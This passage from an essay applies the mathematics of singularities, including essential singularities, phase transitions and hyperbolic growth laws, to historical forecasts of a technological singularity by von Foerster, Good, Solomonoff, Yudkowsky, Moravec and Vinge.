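| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | size 1, after 16 turns |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁴³⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | size 1, after 159 turns |

The limit is infinity from the right and zero from the left. Along the imaginary axis there is no limit, because the value moves around a circle of radius 1, faster and faster.

Two theorems show that this is typical. According to the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. The great Picard theorem is stronger. Inside any such disc, the function takes every complex value infinitely many times, with at most one exception. For exp(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 5, for example, at z = 1/(1.609 + 2πik) for any whole number k, since 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5. The solution for k = 1 is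 0.15 away from zero, the one for k = 100 is 0.0016 away, and larger values of k give solutions that are closer still.

### Hossenfelder's reading: extrapolation fails

In *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder warned readers that "essential" was not a filler word and asked what von Neumann could have meant by it. (She credits the sentence to a biography by Ulam rather than to the *Bulletin* article.) Her answer was a breakdown of predictability. She gave the example of exp(−1/x), which goes to zero at x = 0 along with all its derivatives. At that point "you don't know what happens next", because a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from.

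A version of her example that works on a timeline is

f(t) = 0 up to t = 0, and f(t) = exp(−1/t) afterwards

| t | f(t) | Growth rate per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The two pieces join smoothly at t = 0. For positive t the slope is exp(−1/t)/t². As t approaches zero, the exponential shrinks much faster than dividing by t² can enlarge it, and at t = 0.01 the slope is only about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Each further derivative brings in more powers of 1/t, but the exponential still shrinks faster, so every derivative at t = 0 is exactly zero. Someone who measured the level, slope, curvature and higher trends up to that moment would find no sign of the coming rise.

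Two details of the post need correcting. First, exp(−1/x) tends to zero only as x approaches 0 from the right. From the left it goes to infinity, and at x = −0.1 it is already 22,026, so f has to be set to zero up to t = 0 instead of following the formula throughout. Second, f does have a Taylor series at t = 0, which is built from its derivatives there, although Hossenfelder writes that no series expansion around a point is possible when all the derivatives are zero. Every term of the series is zero, so it converges to zero everywhere, which is correct up to t = 0 and wrong at every later time. This is worse for a forecaster than having no series, because a series that diverged would at least show that something was wrong.

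However, the curve is an odd model for a technological explosion. Nothing in it becomes infinite, and f levels off below 1. Its growth rate is highest at the start and then falls, whereas the growth rate of a hyperbola keeps rising until the blow-up. The singularity in f also comes at the beginning of the rise, not at the end as in a hyperbola.

Prediction also becomes possible again soon after t = 0. An observer who can detect a change of one part in a thousand notices f at t = 0.14, and one who can detect a millionth notices it at t = 0.07, long before the curve reaches half its ceiling at t = 1.44. Anyone who guesses the form of the curve can plot −1/log f against time, get a straight line, and predict the rest. Forecasters never regain the ability to predict in this way when the ball is near the top of a ridge.

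The function f satisfies the equation t²·(df/dt) = f at every moment, but the equation also holds if f stays at zero forever, or if we multiply its values after t = 0 by any constant. In Boussinesq's singular solutions, the equation left the date of the change undetermined. Here the date is fixed at t = 0, but we could not determine the size of the change even from a perfect record of the past.

Hossenfelder did not think any of this vindicated the technological singularity. She wrote that it had about 17 definitions, none of which involved a real singularity, and she saw no reason to expect the laws of physics to stop working. She allowed that forecasting might fail in practice, because predicting what an artificial intelligence will do might require something more powerful than it. One of her readers replied that this was enough. For 50,000 years, the reader argued, people could safely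 predict that their descendants would eat, talk, live in groups and have children, but even that forecast is in doubt if machines might replace humans.

### Time is a line

The failure in f comes from joining two different functions, and an isolated essential singularity does not have to produce it. The function exp(−1/z) is analytic away from zero, so its Taylor series around any nonzero point gives the right values nearby. Knowing an analytic function exactly over a short interval determines it everywhere that continuation can reach. A mathematician who knew exp(−1/t) exactly between t = 1 and t = 2 could continue it through the complex plane, around zero, and find the correct value of 22,026 at t = −0.1. A natural boundary is a barrier that no path of continuation can cross or go around. The series z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + ... has one along the whole circle of radius 1. If Ulam wanted a point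 beyond which continuation is impossible, "natural boundary" would have been the better term.

Forecasters can't take such a detour, because history has only one dimension. But the theorems describing the wild behavior of essential singularities don't apply on a line either. Let t now be the time left before the singularity. As t falls from 1 to 0.1, exp(1/t) grows from 2.7 to 22,026, without oscillating or taking every possible value. To someone living through it, this would look like any other blow-up, only steeper.

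Other functions remain erratic even along a line. The function sin(1/t)/t swings between about 1/t and −1/t, and the swings become larger and closer together as t approaches zero, so it takes every real value infinitely often. Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.01 it completes about 14 cycles, and between 0.01 and 0.001 about 143. A forecaster who knew the formula perfectly could still fail, because near t = 0.01 an error of 0.0003 in the date can turn a peak into a trough. A history that followed this curve would consist of ever larger booms and collapses, whereas Ulam's sentence describes steadily accelerating progress.

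The growth equation that leads to a blow-up, dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), produces milder singularities. With t as the time left, its solution is

x = (e·a·t)^(−1/e)

If e = 1, this is 1/(a·t), which has a pole. If e = 0.5, it is 4/(a·t)², which has a pole that multiplying by t² removes. If 1/e is not a whole number, the singularity is a branch point, meaning that following the function once around it in the complex plane gives a different value from the starting one. For e = 2, one loop changes the sign. Hyperbolic growth, which writers on the singularity usually have in mind, therefore never gives an essential singularity.

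A formula with a pole also gives values for times after the blow-up, but they are not believable. After the blow-up, t is negative. With e = 1 the quantity returns from minus infinity, which makes no sense for a population, and with e = 0.5 it follows its rise in reverse.

Some growth laws do end in an essential singularity. If the growth rate equals (log x)², the solution is exp(1/t), where t is the time remaining. Sandberg works through a similar law, with a growth rate of 1 + (log x)². Its solution is exp(tan t), where t runs forwards, and it has an essential singularity because tan t has a pole. The feedback in these laws is weaker than in any hyperbolic law, since (log x)² eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of x. Ordinary exponential growth also has an essential singularity, but infinitely far in the future, because replacing t by 1/z turns exp(t) into exp(1/z), and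 z reaches zero only when t is infinite.

### Where essential singularities and phase changes meet

Another reader of the Backreaction post pointed out that water in a freezer also goes through a singularity "in a certain sense". Physicists can define that sense quite exactly, using the complex plane.

The N atomic magnets that always point the same way have an average magnetization of tanh(N·h) in a field h. They have two possible states, up and down, with statistical weights exp(N·h) and exp(−N·h). The free energy is calculated from the logarithm of the sum of these weights, so it is singular wherever the sum is zero. The sum is positive for any real field, but for an imaginary field h = iy it becomes 2cos(N·y), which is zero at y = π/(2N). With ten magnets the nearest zero is 0.157 from the real axis, and with a million it is 0.0000016 away. Nobody can apply an imaginary field, but the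 zeros still affect how the magnetization changes in a real one. As N grows, they approach h = 0, and the smooth S-curve of the magnetization steepens into a jump.

This is the Lee–Yang theory of phase transitions. *Singularities in Free Energy* (2020) shows how the density of zeros at the transition point determines the type of transition. If the density is above zero, the first derivative of the free energy jumps and the transition is first-order. If the density falls steadily to zero, the first derivative is continuous and only higher derivatives jump or diverge. In the example, the zeros are π/N apart, so their density is 1/π per magnet. The jump is 2π times the density, or 2, which matches the magnetization's change from −1 to +1.

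When magnets are locked together, their free energy has a simple corner at the transition. When a new phase can start as a small droplet, or nucleus, and spread, the droplet causes a subtler singularity at the same point. In the 1960s the physicists Alexander Andreev and Michael Fisher argued that the free energy of a condensing gas has an essential singularity at the transition, and in 1984 Sergei Isakov proved a version of this for the Ising model at low temperatures.

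As in supercooled water, a droplet has to reach a critical size before it can grow. In a flat layer, with convenient constants, forming a droplet of n molecules takes energy 2√n − h·n, where the first term comes from the droplet's edge, the second comes from its area, and h measures how far the system is past the transition. This energy is greatest at the critical size, n = 1/h², where it forms a barrier of height 1/h. At h = 0.1 the critical droplet has 100 molecules and the barrier is 10, while at h = 0.05 they are 400 and 20. The chance of crossing a barrier falls exponentially with its height, so the rate at which the new phase appears is roughly proportional to exp(−1/h).

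That is the function f again, with distance past the transition in place of time. The rate is zero before the transition and all its derivatives are zero at the transition, and no measurement in the old phase reveals the change. Reading Ulam's phrase through f and calling the event a first-order phase change could therefore be two ways of describing the same thing.

The match is imperfect. The Taylor series of *f* converges to the wrong function. At a first-order transition, the free energy has derivatives of every order on the old phase's side, and *On the Singularity of the Free energy at First Order Phase Transition* obtains them as limits from larger and larger finite systems. But in Isakov's case they grow so quickly that the Taylor series diverges at any distance past the transition. Its first several terms still describe the supercooled state well. A forecaster who used them would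 be right about the old phase for as long as it lasted, but would learn nothing about the new one.

This singularity also fails the textbook definition because it is not isolated. *Condensation and Metastability in the 2D Potts Model* finds a "branch point essential singularity" in a model where each site of a grid has one of q states and the transition is first-order if q is above 4. The paper also finds that in a finite grid, the old phase's free energy extends past the transition only to a spinodal point, which moves closer to the transition as the grid grows and merges with it in the infinite limit. In the landscape model, where the magnet crosses as a whole, the old valley survived until h = 1.54 whatever the size of the system. If a new social order can start in one town or one industry and spread, the droplet picture is the better guide, and in a large society extrapolation from the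 old order stops being reliable at the transition itself.

The Kosterlitz–Thouless transition has an essential singularity without any droplets. It occurs in thin films of superfluid helium, which flow without friction when cold. As the film warms, tiny whirlpools that had cancelled each other out in pairs separate, and the frictionless flow ends. Just above the transition, the singular part of the free energy behaves like exp(−2/√t) in suitable units, where t is now the temperature above the threshold. At t = 0.01 this is about two parts in a billion, and all its derivatives vanish at t = 0. The heat capacity therefore shows no visible sign of the transition, and its only bump comes at a higher temperature. Yet the density of the frictionless part of the fluid drops abruptly to zero at the threshold, so measuring the flow clearly reveals a transition that heat measurements alone would miss.

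## Forecasts that reach infinity on a date, 1960 to 1999

Two years after Ulam's article, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960. According to the subtitle, human population would approach infinity on the date in the title if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

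Von Foerster and his colleagues started with births minus deaths per head, which they called productivity. In most species this falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. The population then levels off, as biologists had seen with fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because people communicate. In their account, animals that cannot communicate play something close to a zero-sum game against one another. People form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so productivity should rise with numbers.

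That gives the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), with population as x. The authors tentatively assumed that productivity depended only weakly on numbers, which would mean a small e. They then fitted the law to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%. In this fit e is 1/0.99, or 1.01, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Smith and Moore, in a teaching unit for mathematics students, ask whether the exponent turned out to be small, as the coalition argument had assumed. It did not. The data supported much stronger feedback than the authors' reasoning had led them to expect, and a good fit could not show that cooperation was the cause.

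The statistical uncertainty in the date was five and a half years either way. The figure 2026.87 covers about four days in November, and the choice of Friday the 13th from among them was presumably playful. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculates that, with the evidence available in their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 a forecaster had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation.

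The 4% is misleading because it counts calendar years since the birth of Christ. The fitted curve doubles fewer than five times between then and 1958, and infinitely many times after that. The authors also ran the formula backwards and found a population of one about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past, when populations were very small. It could also fail for very large populations.

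The paper is full of jokes, and readers disagreed about how to take it. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described "earnest and scholarly equations", while Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) maintains that von Foerster was joking but had a point. His target was the quarrel between people who feared famine and people who trusted technology to prevent it. By the formula, the optimists were right about food, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations. This led to the paper's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". By the same formula, the population reaches one person per square metre of land, excluding Antarctica, only about eleven hours before it becomes infinite.

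### The formula against the record

The recorded figures here are rounded United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Formula compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% below |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% below |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% below |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | about equal |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% above |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% above |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | more than 3 times |
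| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | no comparison possible |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted, which made the forecast look better than it was. The mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* on 11 July 1975, when the population was well ahead of the curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby called a 1987 follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to his *Papers on World Population*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993, within a year of the crossing in the table.

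Sandberg dates the failure much earlier, to 1970. Both dates are defensible, because the actual growth rate fell below the formula's long before the actual population did. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.7% in the late 1960s, when actual growth peaked at just over 2%. In the mid-1970s the two rates were about equal, at 1.9%, but the actual population was still larger than the formula's, which took another two decades to catch up. By 1990 the formula's growth rate was 2.7%, and actual growth was about 1.8%. Anyone checking totals in 1985 would have concluded that doomsday was on schedule, although the acceleration that produces a blow-up had already stopped.

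Critics had attacked the formula almost at once. *Science* printed the first letters and the authors' reply together in March 1961 as Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961). Mathematicians and demographers challenged the assumptions behind the equation, IBTimes UK reports, and argued that it took too little account of how fast people can multiply. Births have rarely made even one country grow by more than about 4% a year, but under the formula the whole world grows faster than that from 2002, and by over 50% a year from late 2024. A rate of 50% would be impossible even if every woman and girl had a child each year and nobody died. Sergei Kapitsa later added a limit on human reproduction to the equation. Sandberg notes that the amended curve never reaches infinity and that its growth begins to slow around 2000.

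Von Foerster and his two colleagues replied again in April 1962, under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for what follows from stated assumptions and "forecast" for what someone expects to happen. By that standard the 1960 paper is a projection, since its subtitle states a condition with an "if". The paper ends by proposing a way to keep that condition from being met, a "peoplo-stat", or social thermostat, that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such central control, but the population is still growing because death rates fell too.

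About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, a number the formula gave for 2004. For mid-October 2026, it gave about 2 trillion. The actual population was growing by less than 1% a year, a pace at which it would take more than 80 years to double, whereas the formula's doubling time had fallen to zero. After 13 November, 2026.87 − t is negative, and a negative number has no real 0.99th power, so the formula gives no real number and its singularity is a branch point.

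Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop. More people had produced more inventions, and more inventions had fed more people, until families in richer societies began to have fewer children. Growing wealth then stopped producing more inventors. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might close the loop again, because money can buy machine researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up. I. J. Good had described the machine half of that loop five years after the doomsday paper.

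### Good's explosion contains no infinity

In a 1965 passage that Sandberg quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

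Good does not specify how much better each machine is than its designer, or how long the design takes, and those two numbers determine how capability grows over time. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1 and needs a year to design its successor.

| Each new machine | Each design takes | Capability after 9 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% better than the last | 10% less time than the last | 7.4 | infinite since year 10 |
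| 10% better than the last | one year | 2.4 | 13,800 |
| 10% better than the last | 10% more time than the last | 1.8 | 11 |
| better by half the previous gain, starting from 10% | one year | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In every row a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. Capability reaches infinity in a finite time in one row and grows exponentially in another. In the third, it rises almost linearly, because the extra design time cancels the advantage of being smarter. In the last row, it follows Walsh's series to a ceiling of 1.2, which is too low to leave anyone far behind, so Good needs more than his premises to rule this case out. He does not need capability to become infinite, since a runaway process can have a finite result, as when a stick of dynamite explodes and releases a finite amount of energy.

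Later definitions mostly keep to this sense. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a "chain of events" that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The 2020 paper *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* acknowledges that Good developed no explicit model with a blow-up. It also claims that his words anticipate its "strong", infinite singularity, but nothing in the passage supports that. The paper reaches infinity by adding an equation in which the growth rate of machine intelligence is proportional to machine intelligence itself.

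### Solomonoff's two equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research began under that name, supplied the missing rates in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). One of the paper's milestones was a machine about as good as a person at solving problems in mathematics, science and industry. He expected that within about ten years of building it, people could make ten thousand copies, which would equal the entire community of computer scientists. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its memory could be copied cheaply into the rest.

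At that point the researchers are partly machines, and their research makes machines cheaper. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The first equation describes spending:

dc/dt = R·x

R is the yearly budget. If R is 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The second equation describes progress:

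d(log x)/dt = A·c

In 1985, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that a community twice as large would halve the doubling time, which makes A equal to (log 2)/4, or 0.173.

To see where the infinity comes from, divide the second equation by the first. This gives dx/dc = (A/R)·c, so x rises with the square of c:

x = 1 + (A/2R)·(c² − 1)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves

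dc/dt = R + (A/2)·(c² − 1)

When c is large, only the c² term matters, and growth is hyperbolic. One factor of c comes from the researchers' effect on progress, and the other from the accumulated result of that progress, which makes each dollar buy more researchers.

Solomonoff published blow-up times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R equal to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Solving the equation gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are too high by a negligible amount. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the blow-up by only about 17 years, because falling prices make up for the smaller budget.

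He also attached dates to the model. A machine with the computing power of a brain would have cost perhaps 10 million dollars in 1985, and ten thousand of them 100 billion. With the price halving every four years, the ten thousand would cost 100 million dollars by 2025, the model's starting point. Spending 10 million dollars a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, and the model reaches infinity in 2036. This covers only the price of hardware. He was far less certain about a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anything from 1 to 50 years.

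Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years. But even this more modest claim depends on the part of the curve he distrusted:

| Years from the start (R = 0.1) | Size of the research community | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
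|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | zero |

The community reaches 100 about six weeks before the blow-up, when the price of computing would be halving every two weeks. No factory can replace its equipment that fast. If the equations stop holding once the community reaches ten times its original size, the model supports only a forecast of a tenfold increase in ten years.

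The infinity comes from the second equation's assumption that more researchers make computing power grow faster. If computing power had kept doubling every four years regardless of the number of researchers, the community would have grown exponentially, to about 4.3 after 11 years. Weakening the link between researchers and progress would delay the infinity but not prevent it, even if ten times as many researchers made progress only a quarter faster. The infinity would disappear if research got harder quickly enough. For example, if every doubling of computing power per dollar also doubled the effort needed for the next doubling, growth would be no faster than exponential. Solomonoff recognized the risk. He called the continuing fall in computing costs the critical part of the equations, and wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance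 of the past".

He did not expect forecasting to end at the infinity either. A machine community a hundred times as large as the human one might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year, and he hoped that machines with better models and more computing power would predict the social effects. Prediction would still have limits, because a public prediction can change what people do and so turn out false, and sometimes any one of several predictions would come true if someone announced it.

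### Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law

In November 1996 Yudkowsky posted a shorter version to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Chalmers later quoted this version, in which the intervals between doublings of computer power keep halving, and the power becomes infinite four years after machine researchers reach human equivalence. Each doubling takes two "subjective" years, as counted by a program running at the current speed. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, copied the passage into his reply of 17 November.

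Yudkowsky's argument has a fixed number of researchers who become faster and needs no budget, whereas Solomonoff's has a growing number of researchers whom money has to pay for. Yudkowsky wrote that no enhanced smartness was needed, only "recursive Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, though people often use the term loosely for growth in computing power in general. Papworth, in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a version of the argument in which computers match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021. The four-year series would then have ended in 2025.

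In his reply, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that power would double every two subjective years. The second objection challenges the assumption that produces the infinity, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes more work than the one before by a constant factor, the calendar time per doubling is multiplied by half that factor, because the researchers are twice as fast each time.

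| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar time, compared with the last | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| the same | half | 4 years |
| 1.5 times | three quarters | 8 years |
| 1.9 times | 95% | 40 years |
| 2 times | the same | never |

In the last row, the machines think ever faster, but computer power still doubles every two years, as it did when people did the work. A fixed delay also prevents the blow-up. If every doubling requires a month of manufacturing that faster thinking cannot shorten, then infinitely many doublings take infinitely many months. Growth would settle at one doubling a month, which is very fast, but computer power would still be finite on every date.

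Leitl (1996), writing to the same list a day after Hanson, disputed the starting point. He thought computing was already in a "saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising, and expected progress to come in jumps separated by waits for new technology. He was wrong if he meant that large gains were over. But Yudkowsky's series depends on every doubling following promptly, and a single long wait would delay the date by the length of that wait.

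### Moravec's test of the feedback

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several feedbacks to see which of them produce an infinity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. He first assumed V = exp(W), so that each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. People working alone add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, and the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V, and both quantities become infinite on a definite date. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

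dW/dt = 1 + V

This also reaches infinity in a finite time. If computer speed would double every two years without the machines' help, it becomes infinite two years after computers contribute as much as people do. Yudkowsky's argument gives four years because it advances in steps. Making the speed-up continuous reduces that to 2.9 years, and including human workers, as Moravec does, reduces it to two.

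Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". The formula fits innovations that multiply one another's effects, such as a better algorithm running on a better chip design. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The following table measures time from W = 0, in units of the time people alone take to add one unit of knowledge. The row for W^1.1 is an added case that falls between his.

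| Computer speed V | Time until W is infinite |
|---|---|
| exp(W) | 0.69 |
| exp(√W) | 1.64 |
| exp(W^(1/4)) | 22.7 |
| W² | 1.57 |
| W^1.1 | 10.1 |
| W | never (exponential growth) |

The W² case surprised him. It would arise if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. Neither trend alone would make W infinite in a finite time, but together they give W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

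Adding up the time each unit of knowledge takes shows why the line falls where it does. When computers do nearly all the work, the nth unit takes about 1/V(n) units of time. If V = W², the times are 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which add up to about 1.64, so knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. If V = W, they are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., whose sum grows without limit. All of Moravec's infinities depend on the assumption that speed rises enough faster than knowledge for these times to have a finite sum.

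In 1999 Moravec guessed that some exotic, uncomputable kind of growth lay between the exponential and the blow-up. He corrected this in a second note, Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Growth laws that use logarithms lie between the two, starting with the double exponential that Sandberg also discusses. Multiplying its growth rate, 1 + log x, by 1 + log(1 + log x) gives an exponential of an exponential of an exponential, which is still finite on every date. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes growth reach infinity on a finite date again, and Moravec could keep adding layers of logarithms indefinitely.

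Other members of the Extropians' list had already questioned the value of such equations. In a post of 19 November, Finney (1999) doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The equations determine the shape of the curve but not its starting date, and Finney also noticed that Moravec's dates were slipping. In 1988 Moravec had expected enough computing power for human-level AI in a 10-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030, but he now expected human-level machines by 2040.

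Hanson (1999), answering Finney three days later, argued that diminishing returns did not settle the matter, because each input to growth can have diminishing returns while all of them together have increasing returns. Suppose doubling computers alone raises output by 52%, and doubling researchers alone does the same. If the effects multiply, doubling both raises output by 130%, more than doubling it. Hanson also complained that Moravec and others were reinventing fifty years of economics. He argued that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and that the best guide is which ones have explained actual growth over thousands of years.

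That is a better test than mathematical taste, but the 1960 formula would have passed it. The formula matched two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7%, yet the growth rate stopped following it about fifteen years after publication. A record of past growth can show that a feedback has been at work, but in 1960 it could not show that parents would go on having as many children as they grew richer.

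## Vinge and the singularity as a limit of prediction, 1983 to 2016

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. He claimed that if technology creates minds more capable than ours, those minds will drive events, and people will no longer be able to foresee or understand what happens. Moravec wrote equations for "Vinge's Technological Singularity", but Vinge's own accounts of it contain none and don't require anything to become infinite.

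In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge traced the idea to a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 900-word column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first piece in print on the subject. In the column, he wrote that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew his evidence from fiction, where a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, or the world would have changed too much to be intelligible.

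Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave a longer account in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium in Ohio where Moravec also spoke. It appears in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21*. Vinge reasoned from the history of problem-solving. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error on living creatures. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster than we do would be as far from us as we are from other animals. At that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030, through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology.

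The only growth law Vinge mentions is an "exponential runaway", which stays finite at every date. In his sentence about models, he claims that the rules will change, which is a phase change, and that people's present models will not cover the new rules, which is a limit of prediction.

How far prediction fails depends on what kind of superhuman mind Vinge meant. He called a human-level mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman". If it ran a million times faster, a person would need almost two years to do one minute of its thinking. People could in principle work out what it would do, but their forecasts would arrive too late. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

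Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, and he still made forecasts about it. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves. A mind that wanted to live for ever would have to keep growing, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop. These forecasts may be wrong, but they show that he believed something could be known about such minds.

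### The horizon and the singularity of a black hole

Vinge's idea is usually explained by comparison with a black hole, but the comparison conflates the black hole's event horizon with its singularity. The event horizon is a surface from inside which no light or other signal can escape. The singularity, where curvature is infinite, lies at the centre. The Long Now Foundation puts Vinge's metaphor next to a remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking that at the singularity the laws of science, and with them our ability to predict, would break down. Vinge's 1983 sentence also refers to the centre, although the horizon is what makes a black hole impenetrable to someone outside.

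A horizon blocks observation, which is different from blocking prediction. The table gives general relativity's predictions for a traveller two metres tall who falls feet first, from far away, into a non-spinning black hole.

| Mass of the black hole | Radius of the horizon | Difference in pull between head and feet at the horizon | Time from horizon to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 suns | 30 km | 21 million times Earth's gravity | 0.00007 seconds |
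| 4 million suns | 12 million km | 0.00013 times Earth's gravity | 26 seconds |
| 6.5 billion suns | 19 billion km | far too small to feel | 12 hours |

Nobody outside the horizon can ever see the events in the last column, but a physicist there can calculate them. Most physicists also suspect that horizons keep the rest of the universe predictable by blocking signals from singularities. If such a signal got out, nobody could forecast its effects.

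A traveller crossing a black hole's horizon would find nothing to mark it. The pull on the body grows smoothly, and if the black hole is large, it is imperceptible at the horizon. No instrument on board could locate the horizon either, because whether light can escape from a point depends partly on what falls in later. If enough matter is on its way, someone floating in apparently ordinary empty space could already be inside the horizon.

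The comparison with a black hole supports a claim Vinge did not make, that people could pass the point of no return without noticing and that only later events would settle when they had passed it. It fits his actual claim badly, because an observer can stay outside a black hole forever and never learn what happened inside, whereas anyone who lives long enough will see what comes after the singularity, even if they fail to understand it. Vinge's novel *Across Realtime* describes that failure. Its characters spend the crucial years cut off from time and emerge to find that everyone else has vanished. They can reconstruct how technology had been speeding up, but they can't simply look up what happened.

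Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, thought "singularity" was a poor choice of word. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, he pointed out that scientists already use the word in its mathematical sense. The black-hole comparison also reintroduces infinity, which Vinge's argument does not need.

In 1993 Vinge made a better comparison in passing, likening the approach of the singularity to a shock wave in a fast flow of gas. Across a shock, pressure and density jump by finite amounts. In the simplest model of air, the density rises at most sixfold, however strong the shock. The air ahead doesn't change until the shock arrives, because the shock travels through it faster than sound. A shock is therefore abrupt and comes without warning, but it involves no infinity and no permanently hidden region.

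### The symposium of 1998

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

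Selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include Vinge's restatement of his idea in two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and once it exists, it will lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In a 1995 *Wired* interview (on record at Elon University), he had made the stronger claim that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so some forecasts could still succeed.

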